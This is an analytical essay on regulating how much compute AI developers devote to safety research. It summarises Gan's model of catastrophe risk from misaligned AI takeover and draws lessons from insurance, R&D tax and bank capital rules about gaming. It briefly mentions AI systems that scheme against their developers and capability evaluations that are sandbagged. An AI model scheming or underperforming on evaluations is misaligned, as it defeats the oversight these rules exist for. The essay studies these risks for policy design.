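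Other estimates of the danger are much lower. According to Gan, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI takes over this century at 25 percent, and the median answer in surveys of AI researchers is between 5 and 10 percent. Gan repeats the main calculation with starting probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The resulting numbers change a great deal, but the ranking of the main options stays the same.

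### Why safety research comes first

Safety knowledge is more useful the earlier the company acquires it, because it protects everything the company builds afterwards. Knowledge acquired in the last month protects almost nothing, since the danger in the baseline ends with the period. Diverting a percentage point of compute from customers also reduces service much less in month 1 than in month 17, because the company starts with fewer chips and weaker models.

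With σ allowed to change, these effects determine how the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should move:

growth rate of s/i = 2 × (growth rate of σ) − 2λ/A − G + 2r − μ × dF/dt

A is the danger still ahead, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), and μ measures how much the value of customers' compute rises as models improve. If σ is constant, only the discount rate raises the ratio. The growth of compute, less discounting, would by itself lower the ratio by about 10.5 percent a month, and the remaining terms make it fall faster.

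The most important condition is that safety research does not become more productive too quickly. If σ grew by more than 5.5 percent a month, the ratio could start to rise. If σ depends on capability, it would have to increase more than 3.2-fold over the whole period for the ratio to rise, and even that might not be enough. The result also requires that neither share has reached a limit, and it applies to the ratio of safety's share to customers' share, not to safety's share alone.

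To measure the effect of timing, Gan gives the regulator a budget of 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so all the extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share. Every rule in this table except the first uses the same budget.

| Rule | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
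|---|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Early, in two steps | 26% for 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| Early, in twelve steps | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |
| Late, in two steps | 5% for 12 months, then 21% | 69% |

The main result is a fall in the probability from 75 to 51 percent. The same kind of rule lowers a starting probability of 25 percent to 14 percent.

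The late rule is an addition, calculated from the same equations, to show what happens if a company waits for a capability threshold before raising its safety share. It does badly because only six of the 18 months remain when the share rises, too few for the company to learn much, even though about 88 percent of the danger is still ahead. The AI Futures Project objects that a constant cap on AI research gains most of its extra time while capability is low, but in this model that is when a month of learning is worth most.

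The size of the share matters as well as its timing. The share ptd wants by an ECI score of 205 is 25 percent. If the company held to that share from the start and took the compute from customers, it would leave a probability of about 46 percent, and customers would lose about a quarter of their service.

The two-step early rule would be awkward in practice. Suppose the company starts with 100 units of compute. Safety research would get 26 units at first and about 104 after a year, when total compute has quadrupled. Its allocation would then drop to 20 units overnight, just as the models were becoming dangerous. That drop would probably be hard for a regulator to defend or a safety team to plan around. The twelve-step rule declines more smoothly and does slightly better.

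The model also leaves out monitoring. A company could sensibly reduce safety research's share late in the period while spending much more on monitoring.

### Taking compute from capability research too

A company can take compute for safety from capability research as well as from serving customers. Taking it from capability research slows AI development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level. But it also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models.

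How much customers lose from the wait depends on how the company can use its research chips at the end of the period, when it no longer needs capability research. If the chips can serve customers immediately, each month of delay causes a large loss. If the chips are unsuitable or customers cannot use more compute, the loss is much smaller. Gan calculates both cases for twelve-step rules.

| Service customers give up | Compute from customers only | Also from research, if its chips can later serve customers | Also from research, if they cannot |
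|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

At the smallest budget, cutting capability research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. At the largest, it lowers the probability by 9 to 16 points, because customers have so little compute left that taking more from them causes a large loss. The best rules cut capability research mostly at the start, when the models are still fairly safe, and this delays every later capability level.

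The small-budget result depends heavily on assuming that capability research gets half the compute. When it gets more than 64 percent, each percentage point taken from it causes less delay, and it becomes the better source of compute for safety even if all its chips could later serve customers. Anthropic may already be past that level. Gan infers from its stock-market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below 64 percent. Still, Gan concludes from these accounts that Anthropic should fund extra safety research by slowing capability research, not by rationing customers further.

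That seems a better guide for a real commitment than the baseline result, but a company in a race would probably cut the customers' share unless the commitment prevented it.

### Choosing a share before knowing how well safety research works

A company that promises a share in advance cannot know how productive its safety research will be. Gan tests whether this matters by defining 13 possible worlds. In some, safety research is a quarter or half as productive as in the baseline. In others, knowledge gained early loses half its value by the end of the period, danger continues afterward, or safety research also advances capabilities. The test covers 11,804 ways of dividing compute in constant shares.

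Li Gan compares spending rules by regret, the extra probability of catastrophe that comes from not knowing which of 13 possible worlds is the real one. In the world where the only change is that safety research advances capabilities, a rule that gives safety 14.5 percent leaves a 58.7 percent probability of catastrophe. A regulator who had known in advance that this was the real world could have reached 53.2 percent within the same budget, so the regret is about 5.4 points. The minimax-regret rule is the one whose largest regret across the 13 worlds is smallest.

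With the 11.5 percent budget, and research chips that can later serve customers, the same rule wins, with 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers. Its regret rounds to zero in the ten worlds without capability spillover. With the other budgets, or if the chips cannot serve customers, the chosen rules have a regret of at most 0.28 points in those worlds.

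A constant share gives up so little because the service customers lose does not depend on how well safety research works. The regulator therefore knows in advance which rules keep that loss acceptable, and the ranking of those rules barely changes with how effective the research is. If the research turns out to be weak, the regulator will be disappointed with the outcome but would not have chosen a very different share.

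The rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. When safety research is a quarter as productive, the rule reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent, yet its regret is zero because no affordable constant share does better. The test also compares constant shares only with one another, and in the baseline a well-timed share beats the best constant one by almost 7 points.

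In the worlds with capability spillover, Gan assumes that safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much per chip-hour as capability research does, the same rate the AI Futures Project used. The largest regret then rises to 5.9 points, mainly because the fixed share is too low. Spillover brings customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose, and an informed regulator would use that room in the budget for more safety research. Harm from the safety research is a smaller factor, since the same rule leaves 58.1 percent without spillover and 58.7 percent with it.

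This result is surprising because people often worry that safety research will speed up AI development. It holds for one modest level of spillover, but it suggests where measurement would help. Learning in advance whether spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. An auditor who classifies safety projects already collects some of the relevant evidence.

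### Why growth models recommend the opposite

Economists who model growth and catastrophe have often found that safety's share should rise over time. Jones (2010), in *Life and Growth*, described an economy that divides its scientists and workers between making consumption goods and saving lives. The value of an extra year of life, measured in years of consumption, is:

ū × c^(γ − 1) − 1/(γ − 1)

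Here c is consumption, ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. When γ is 2, the expression becomes ū × c − 1. If ū × c is then 5, a year of life is worth four years of consumption. After consumption doubles, it is worth nine. A richer society therefore moves people from making goods to saving lives.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) applied this reasoning to dangers that economic growth creates and that threaten everyone at once. Safety's share does not always rise in this model either. If extra consumption loses its value fast enough, safety eventually takes nearly all the scientists and workers. But if it loses value more slowly, and safety spending reduces risk more strongly than consumption increases it, safety's share shrinks towards zero. A later paper with the same title (Trammell and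 Aschenbrenner, 2025) keeps the idea that wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety.

Gan gives three reasons for reaching a different answer:

- The service budget values a unit of service equally at every date, apart from discounting inside the service measure. In the growth models, people care less about extra consumption as they become richer.
- Danger ends when the period does, so safety knowledge has less and less left to protect.
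- Learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. As total compute grows, a percentage point becomes more valuable to customers but no more useful for safety research.

The first two are reasonable for a period of 18 months, though the second assumes that a company that finishes without disaster is safe afterward. The growth models describe changes over generations, so the two approaches do not really contradict each other.

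The third assumption is the most doubtful, because a growing company can run more experiments of a given size with the same share of its compute. If the part of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of total compute, compute growth would no longer be a reason to do safety research early, though the other reasons would remain.

Two other papers model related questions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in most scenarios, a finding about the amount of spending rather than its timing. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) looked at philanthropists, who can invest their money while they wait. It tentatively concluded that they should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They were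 spending at most 3 percent at the time. A company has even less reason to wait in one respect, because it cannot save an unused chip-hour for later.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for delay is that later AI systems could make each chip-hour of safety research far more productive. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers some early evidence for this. It describes AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that looked for training methods to reduce problems such as deception and flattery. Their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. However, the humans could not keep revising their ideas after seeing results, and researchers already knew how to measure these failures. It is less clear how well agents would do on problems that nobody can yet measure.

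Bostrom (2026) also favours taking the extra time late. In a model based on the interests of people alive today, the best strategy under many settings is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The case for speed rests partly on the benefits people would get from advanced AI, not only on when safety research works best.

The main difficulty is that a company must be able to trust the AIs that do its research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a programme in which each generation of AI helps people align the next one and estimate whether it is scheming, or secretly working against them. The plan requires that the first generation is not scheming. Researchers have to establish this before they rely on its work, so at least this part of safety research cannot wait.

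Early findings may also fail to transfer to later systems. In a companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan tests both this and rising productivity by asking when a company should stop capability research for 12 months and move the freed chips to safety. If productivity is constant and knowledge keeps its value, the company should stop immediately, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. It should also stop immediately if productivity triples over the period and knowledge keeps its value. If productivity is constant but half of the earliest knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time to stop is month 2, though the gain from waiting is negligible. If productivity triples and knowledge also fades, the best time is month 9, but waiting lowers the final probability only from 30 to 27 percent.

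A tripling may be too small if AI agents take over most of the research, so the next table applies Gan's equations to larger increases, with three of the earlier rules and the same budget. The danger in each column is set so that a constant 5 percent share leaves a 75 percent probability.

| Safety share | Constant productivity | Tenfold rise | Tenfold rise, half of the earliest knowledge fades | Hundredfold rise |
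|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% for 12 months, then 5% | 52% | 45% | 54% | 36% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 45% | 52% | 24% |
| 5% for 12 months, then 21% | 69% | 56% | 58% | 32% |

A tenfold rise removes the advantage of acting early over holding the share constant, and a hundredfold rise makes holding it constant better. But the late rule never comes first, because a 14.8 percent share produces about two thirds as much extra learning in the last six months as a 21 percent share, and the 14.8 percent share has already been adding knowledge for a year by then.

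A gradual increase might beat all three if productivity really rose a hundredfold. That would be a reason to start with a substantial share and increase it, but not to start from almost nothing. The company would also have to recognise the rise in productivity as it happened, but a capability score such as the ECI does not measure how much useful safety research a model can do.

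## Evidence on gaming from health insurance, research subsidies and bank capital

Gan's model assumes that a company gives safety research the whole share it owes. Nobody knows whether AI developers would do this, because no government has enforced a safety share. But governments have enforced similar rules in other industries, and economists have measured how companies responded. US health insurers must spend a minimum share of their premiums on care. Chinese companies get a large tax cut if they spend a large enough share of their revenue on research. Banks must fund riskier loans with more of their shareholders' money, and large banks estimate the risk themselves, which makes this rule the closest to a safety share indexed to capability.

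### Insurers and the 80 percent rule

The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 set a minimum medical loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical claims. Since 2011 the minimum has been 80 percent for individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for large employers. An insurer that falls short refunds the difference. If it collects $100 from individuals and pays $79 in claims, it owes them $1. *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) reports that refunds for 2011 came to more than $1 billion.

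The refund is a better penalty than the fines in state AI laws because it grows with the shortfall. Under an equivalent rule, a developer would save nothing by missing its compute target. It could also give the missing chip-hours to outside safety researchers instead of money.

It also matters that the federal rule applies to what insurers actually spent. Before 2011, 29 states had their own minimum ratios, but regulators mostly applied them to insurers' forecasts. In states that required a ratio of at least 75 percent for individual coverage, more than 40 percent of that coverage was in plans that missed the minimum in 2010. A developer's forecast of next year's safety compute would probably be no more reliable than the insurers' forecasts were.

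A drawback of the refund is that it can weaken an insurer's incentive to hold down claims. Suppose an insurer collects $100 and pays $75 in claims. It refunds $5 and keeps $20 for administration and profit. If claims rise to $80, it refunds nothing and still keeps $20. The insurer pays staff to negotiate with hospitals and question unnecessary treatment, but while claims are below $80, any savings on claims go to its customers. It can keep more of the $20 as profit by cutting that work and letting claims rise to $80.

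Cicala and colleagues tested this with insurers' accounts from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers whose average ratio was below the minimum before the law with insurers that already met it. In the individual market, the first group's ratio rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the second, nearly all of its average shortfall. Its claims per customer rose about 7 percent on average and 11 percent by 2013, while premiums showed no clear change. In the group market, claims rose about 2 percent, though this estimate is less certain. Insurers complied mostly by spending more on claims, not by lowering premiums as Congress had wanted.

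Marone told the American Economic Association, however, that some of the increase had probably reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs. The data do not show how much of the increase came from more generous coverage and how much from weaker bargaining with hospitals.

A safety floor could discourage efficiency in the same way. Suppose a developer must devote 25 units of compute to safety, and its researchers find a way to get the same results with 15. The developer must still use all 25. If the researchers have other good experiments waiting, they can run them with the 10 units they saved. If they don't, the easiest way to comply is to run the old experiments at a larger scale, and the published share will be the same in both cases. The US agency that runs the insurance rule regularly cited refunds and rising ratios as evidence of success. The average ratio in the individual market rose from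 84.1 percent in 2011 to 92.9 percent in 2016, but the economist Zhao cautions that a higher ratio need not mean better insurance or cheaper care.

### What counts as quality

Insurers can also count spending on quality improvement towards the minimum, such as programmes to reduce medical errors or hospital readmissions. Congress didn't want the rule to discourage this work, but someone then had to decide which expenses qualified. Some insurers counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of staff who did the work, while others added indirect costs, meaning a share of general overheads.

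In January 2022 the US health department proposed changes to the accounting (HHS 2022). The final rule excluded indirect costs, according to the official summary reproduced in ACA Signups' *NBPP 2023 Part 6*. eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality* shows that the regulation now covers only spending "directly related" to improving care. Regulators took eleven years to settle whether indirect costs counted, which is a much easier question than whether a training method is safety research.

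Even so, Cicala and colleagues found little room for relabelling. Quality spending was only about 1 percent of premiums, and a sudden increase would have attracted attention. Together, the permitted adjustments raised the ratio only about 2 percentage points more for insurers that would otherwise have owed a refund than for other insurers.

The evidence from health insurance offers only limited reassurance about AI. Most of an insurer's required spending goes to hospitals and doctors, who keep their own records of the payments, and people rarely disagree about whether a hospital bill is a medical expense. Insurers also report their accounts in a standard form. AI developers run safety work on their own chips, so there is no outside party to confirm what the chips were used for. Nearly all safety compute also falls into a category as debatable as quality improvement, which covered only 1 percent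 of insurers' premiums, so a developer has much more room to stretch the definition.

### China's research thresholds

Relabelling was much more common under InnoCom, a Chinese programme that cuts the income tax rate of qualifying high-tech companies to 15 percent. The standard rate has been 25 percent since a reform in 2008. The reform also set the minimum research and development (R&D) spending needed to qualify, which is 3 percent of sales for large companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 6 percent for small ones. Applicants must also meet conditions on their staff and products, and pass a special audit.

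Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size (3 percent for large companies, 4 percent for medium and 6 percent for small) but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low taxes before the reform, began to cluster only after they lost that advantage. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the tax cut.

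In 2011, the programme raised reported R&D by about 25 percent among large companies near the thresholds, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones. To find out how much of the increase was genuine, Chen and colleagues looked at companies' other administrative expenses. Chinese companies report R&D as part of their administrative expenses, so they can relabel a manager's salary or the cost of a business trip as R&D without changing the total. If many companies did this, other administrative expenses should drop suddenly where R&D reaches the threshold.

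They did drop, at large companies by 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D those companies needed to qualify. Some of the drop may have been innocent, since a company might start recording its R&D properly once a tax cut depended on it. But when Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was innocent, most of their estimates barely changed.

They then fitted a model of companies' choices to these patterns and estimated that, on average, 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabelled spending. This is a share of all reported R&D, including what companies would have done anyway. An earlier draft, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018, revised November 2019), estimated that relabelling made up 30 percent of the increase alone. Even so, the median company that raised its R&D to qualify increased its genuine R&D spending by about 16 percent.

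If an AI developer relabelled at the average rate for R&D among Chinese companies, a reported safety share of 25 percent would mean a real share of about 19 percent. One Chinese company in ten relabelled more than 42 percent of its reported R&D, and at that rate the real safety share would be about 14 percent. These figures are only illustrations, since AI developers face different incentives and would have different auditors.

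Companies that found real R&D hardest to expand relabelled the most. A developer with few experienced safety researchers would be in a similar position if its required share rose quickly. Larger rewards also encouraged relabelling. In a simulation with a 6 percent threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

Companies do not seem to have understated their sales, the denominator, to reach the threshold. The tax office had invoices from their business partners, and managers wanted high sales because these reflected well on them. This supports using total compute as the denominator for a safety share, since outsiders have records of that too. The numerator is harder to protect. China's special audits did not stop companies from relabelling expenses, partly because an auditor who sees one company's expenses may struggle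 to tell which ones are mislabelled.

Chen and colleagues detected the relabelling by comparing thousands of companies. There are too few frontier developers for a cluster to be visible, but an auditor could still look for relabelling within one company. If safety's share of compute rose from 15 to 25 percent just before a deadline while product reliability's share fell from 12 to 2 percent, the auditor could check whether reliability work had been relabelled as safety. This requires a breakdown of the company's compute from before the rule existed, which is a good reason to start collecting that data early.

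One finding favours thresholds. Chen and colleagues calculate that, where relabelling is easy, a threshold can produce more real R&D for the money than an ordinary tax credit, because officials can concentrate their audits on the companies that cross it. That advantage would be small in AI, where auditors could examine every frontier developer whether the commitment used a step or a ramp.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

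A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its shareholders. Losses on loans reduce capital first, so a bank with more of it can survive larger losses. Deposit insurance and possible bailouts shift some of the cost of failure to other people, so banks tend to hold less capital than would be best for the public. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

The first international rules, Basel I, sorted loans into broad categories and applied a flat capital requirement to each. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A higher estimate meant a higher requirement. Supervisors had to approve the models, and many banks had more than 100 models.

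Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, could test whether banks were making honest estimates because German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. A company might therefore borrow from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

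For the same company in the same year, risk estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that didn't. At the median estimate, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Bad luck in forecasting doesn't explain the difference well, because the banks charged similar or higher interest rates on the loans they had reported as safer. They seem to have known about the risk and priced it in.

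Banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. For the quarter of loans they rated safest, banks estimated an average default risk of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted. Banks short of capital also reported lower risks than other banks did for the same borrower. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the loans they studied by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

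The banks could understate risk without openly falsifying anything. The understatement was mostly in loans made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when those loans moved to the new system, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. Banks needed permission to change an approved model, but some of its inputs depended on judgement, and staff could leave out bad news that was hard to verify. Some of the bias may have been unconscious. A bank whose model was too optimistic about a company would tend to win that company's business, so its new loans would include many of the model's mistakes.

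Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and assessed each one separately, but each covered too few loans to prove a bias quickly. They also did not see the interest rates on the loans. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out that large banks had too much influence over their supervisors. They doubt that official models would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too.

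An AI developer could sandbag just as quietly, without anyone deciding to cheat, if its evaluation team spent less time drawing out a model's full ability. Auditors would need evidence of how capable the company privately believes its model is, similar to the evidence the interest rates provided. They could look at which research tasks the company gives the model, what it charges customers and what it tells investors. If a model scores poorly but runs most of the company's experiments, the auditors should distrust the score.

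### A flat minimum beneath an indexed rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of bank supervisors that writes the international rules, let banks keep using their own risk models. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that these models should measure risk more accurately than official formulas, but that banks have an incentive to minimise the results. Basel III therefore sets two floors for the models.

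The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, however safe they appear. Banks calculate their risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a percentage that reflects its risk and adding up the results. The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from its own models by keeping this total at or above 72.5 percent of what the official formula gives.

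Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and must hold capital worth 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The official formula weights the loans at 80 percent, which requires €4.8 billion. The bank's own model weights them at 40 percent, which would require only €2.4 billion, but the output floor raises this to about €3.5 billion. Suppose instead that the official formula also understates the risk and weights the loans at 30 percent. It would then require €1.8 billion, and the output floor even less, but the leverage ratio would still require €3 billion.

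A safety share for AI compute could combine the same protections:

safety share = the largest of m, f(own score) and 0.725 × f(outside score)

Here m is a flat minimum, and f converts a capability score into a required share. The table uses a minimum of 10 percent and the earlier ramp, which rises from 5 percent at a score of 169 to 25 percent at 205. The model's true score is 190 in every row.

| What happens | Outside score | Developer's own score | Share from own score alone | With 72.5% floor | With 10% minimum as well |
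|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests are accurate | 190 | 190 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| The developer understates its score | 190 | 175 | 8.3% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Both tests miss the model's ability | 172 | 172 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10% |

Banks get a discount of up to 27.5 percent because their models may use more information about their loans than the official formula does. A developer also knows more about its AI models than outsiders do, but this is a weak argument for a discount, because that knowledge is most useful when it reveals a danger that the outside tests missed. The rule could use the higher of the two scores, which would bring the share in the second row back to 16.7 percent.

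The flat minimum is crude because, where it applies, it ignores differences in risk or capability. When the leverage ratio sets a bank's requirement, a risky loan needs no more capital than a safe one. In the AI example, a developer owes 10 percent at every score up to 178. But the minimum also reduces the gain from cheating. A developer that lowered its score from 190 to 172 on both tests would avoid 6.7 percentage points of safety compute, instead of the 10 it would avoid without the minimum.

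Banks' estimates are much easier to check than estimates of danger from AI, because borrowers default all the time. If a bank reports a 0.06 percent chance of default and the true chance is 0.53 percent, 10,000 loans should produce about 53 defaults instead of 6. With only 100 loans, there would be no defaults at all about 59 percent of the time, even at the true rate, and nobody could tell that the estimate was wrong. (Both calculations treat defaults as independent.)

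The Basel Committee concluded that banks cannot reliably model the risk of assets that rarely default, and it restricted or removed the use of banks' own models for several types of asset. The chance that a company loses control of its AI is an extreme case of this problem, because there are no past catastrophes to check an estimate against. The problem is worse for the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling than for a capability index, because an auditor can test a model's capabilities again, though the test will not show how dangerous a model with a given score is.

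The limits on banks' models were also slow to arrive. Basel II reached Germany in 2007, and the committee agreed the output floor ten years later, to be phased in from 2022 to 2027. The EU's version of the final reforms took effect only in January 2025, and the UK's is due in January 2027, according to Regnology's *Basel III finalization Basel IV*. The BIS, the central banks' organisation that hosts the committee, reports that the output floor would add about 1.7 percent to large international banks' minimum capital. That figure probably understates the floor's value, because banks gain less from an optimistic model once they know the floor is coming.

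Such a delay would be too harmful in AI regulation, because developers' compute is growing so fast that even a brief gap in the rule could let them put a great deal of it into capability research. A flat minimum should therefore be in place before the first capability score affects how much compute a developer must commit to safety.
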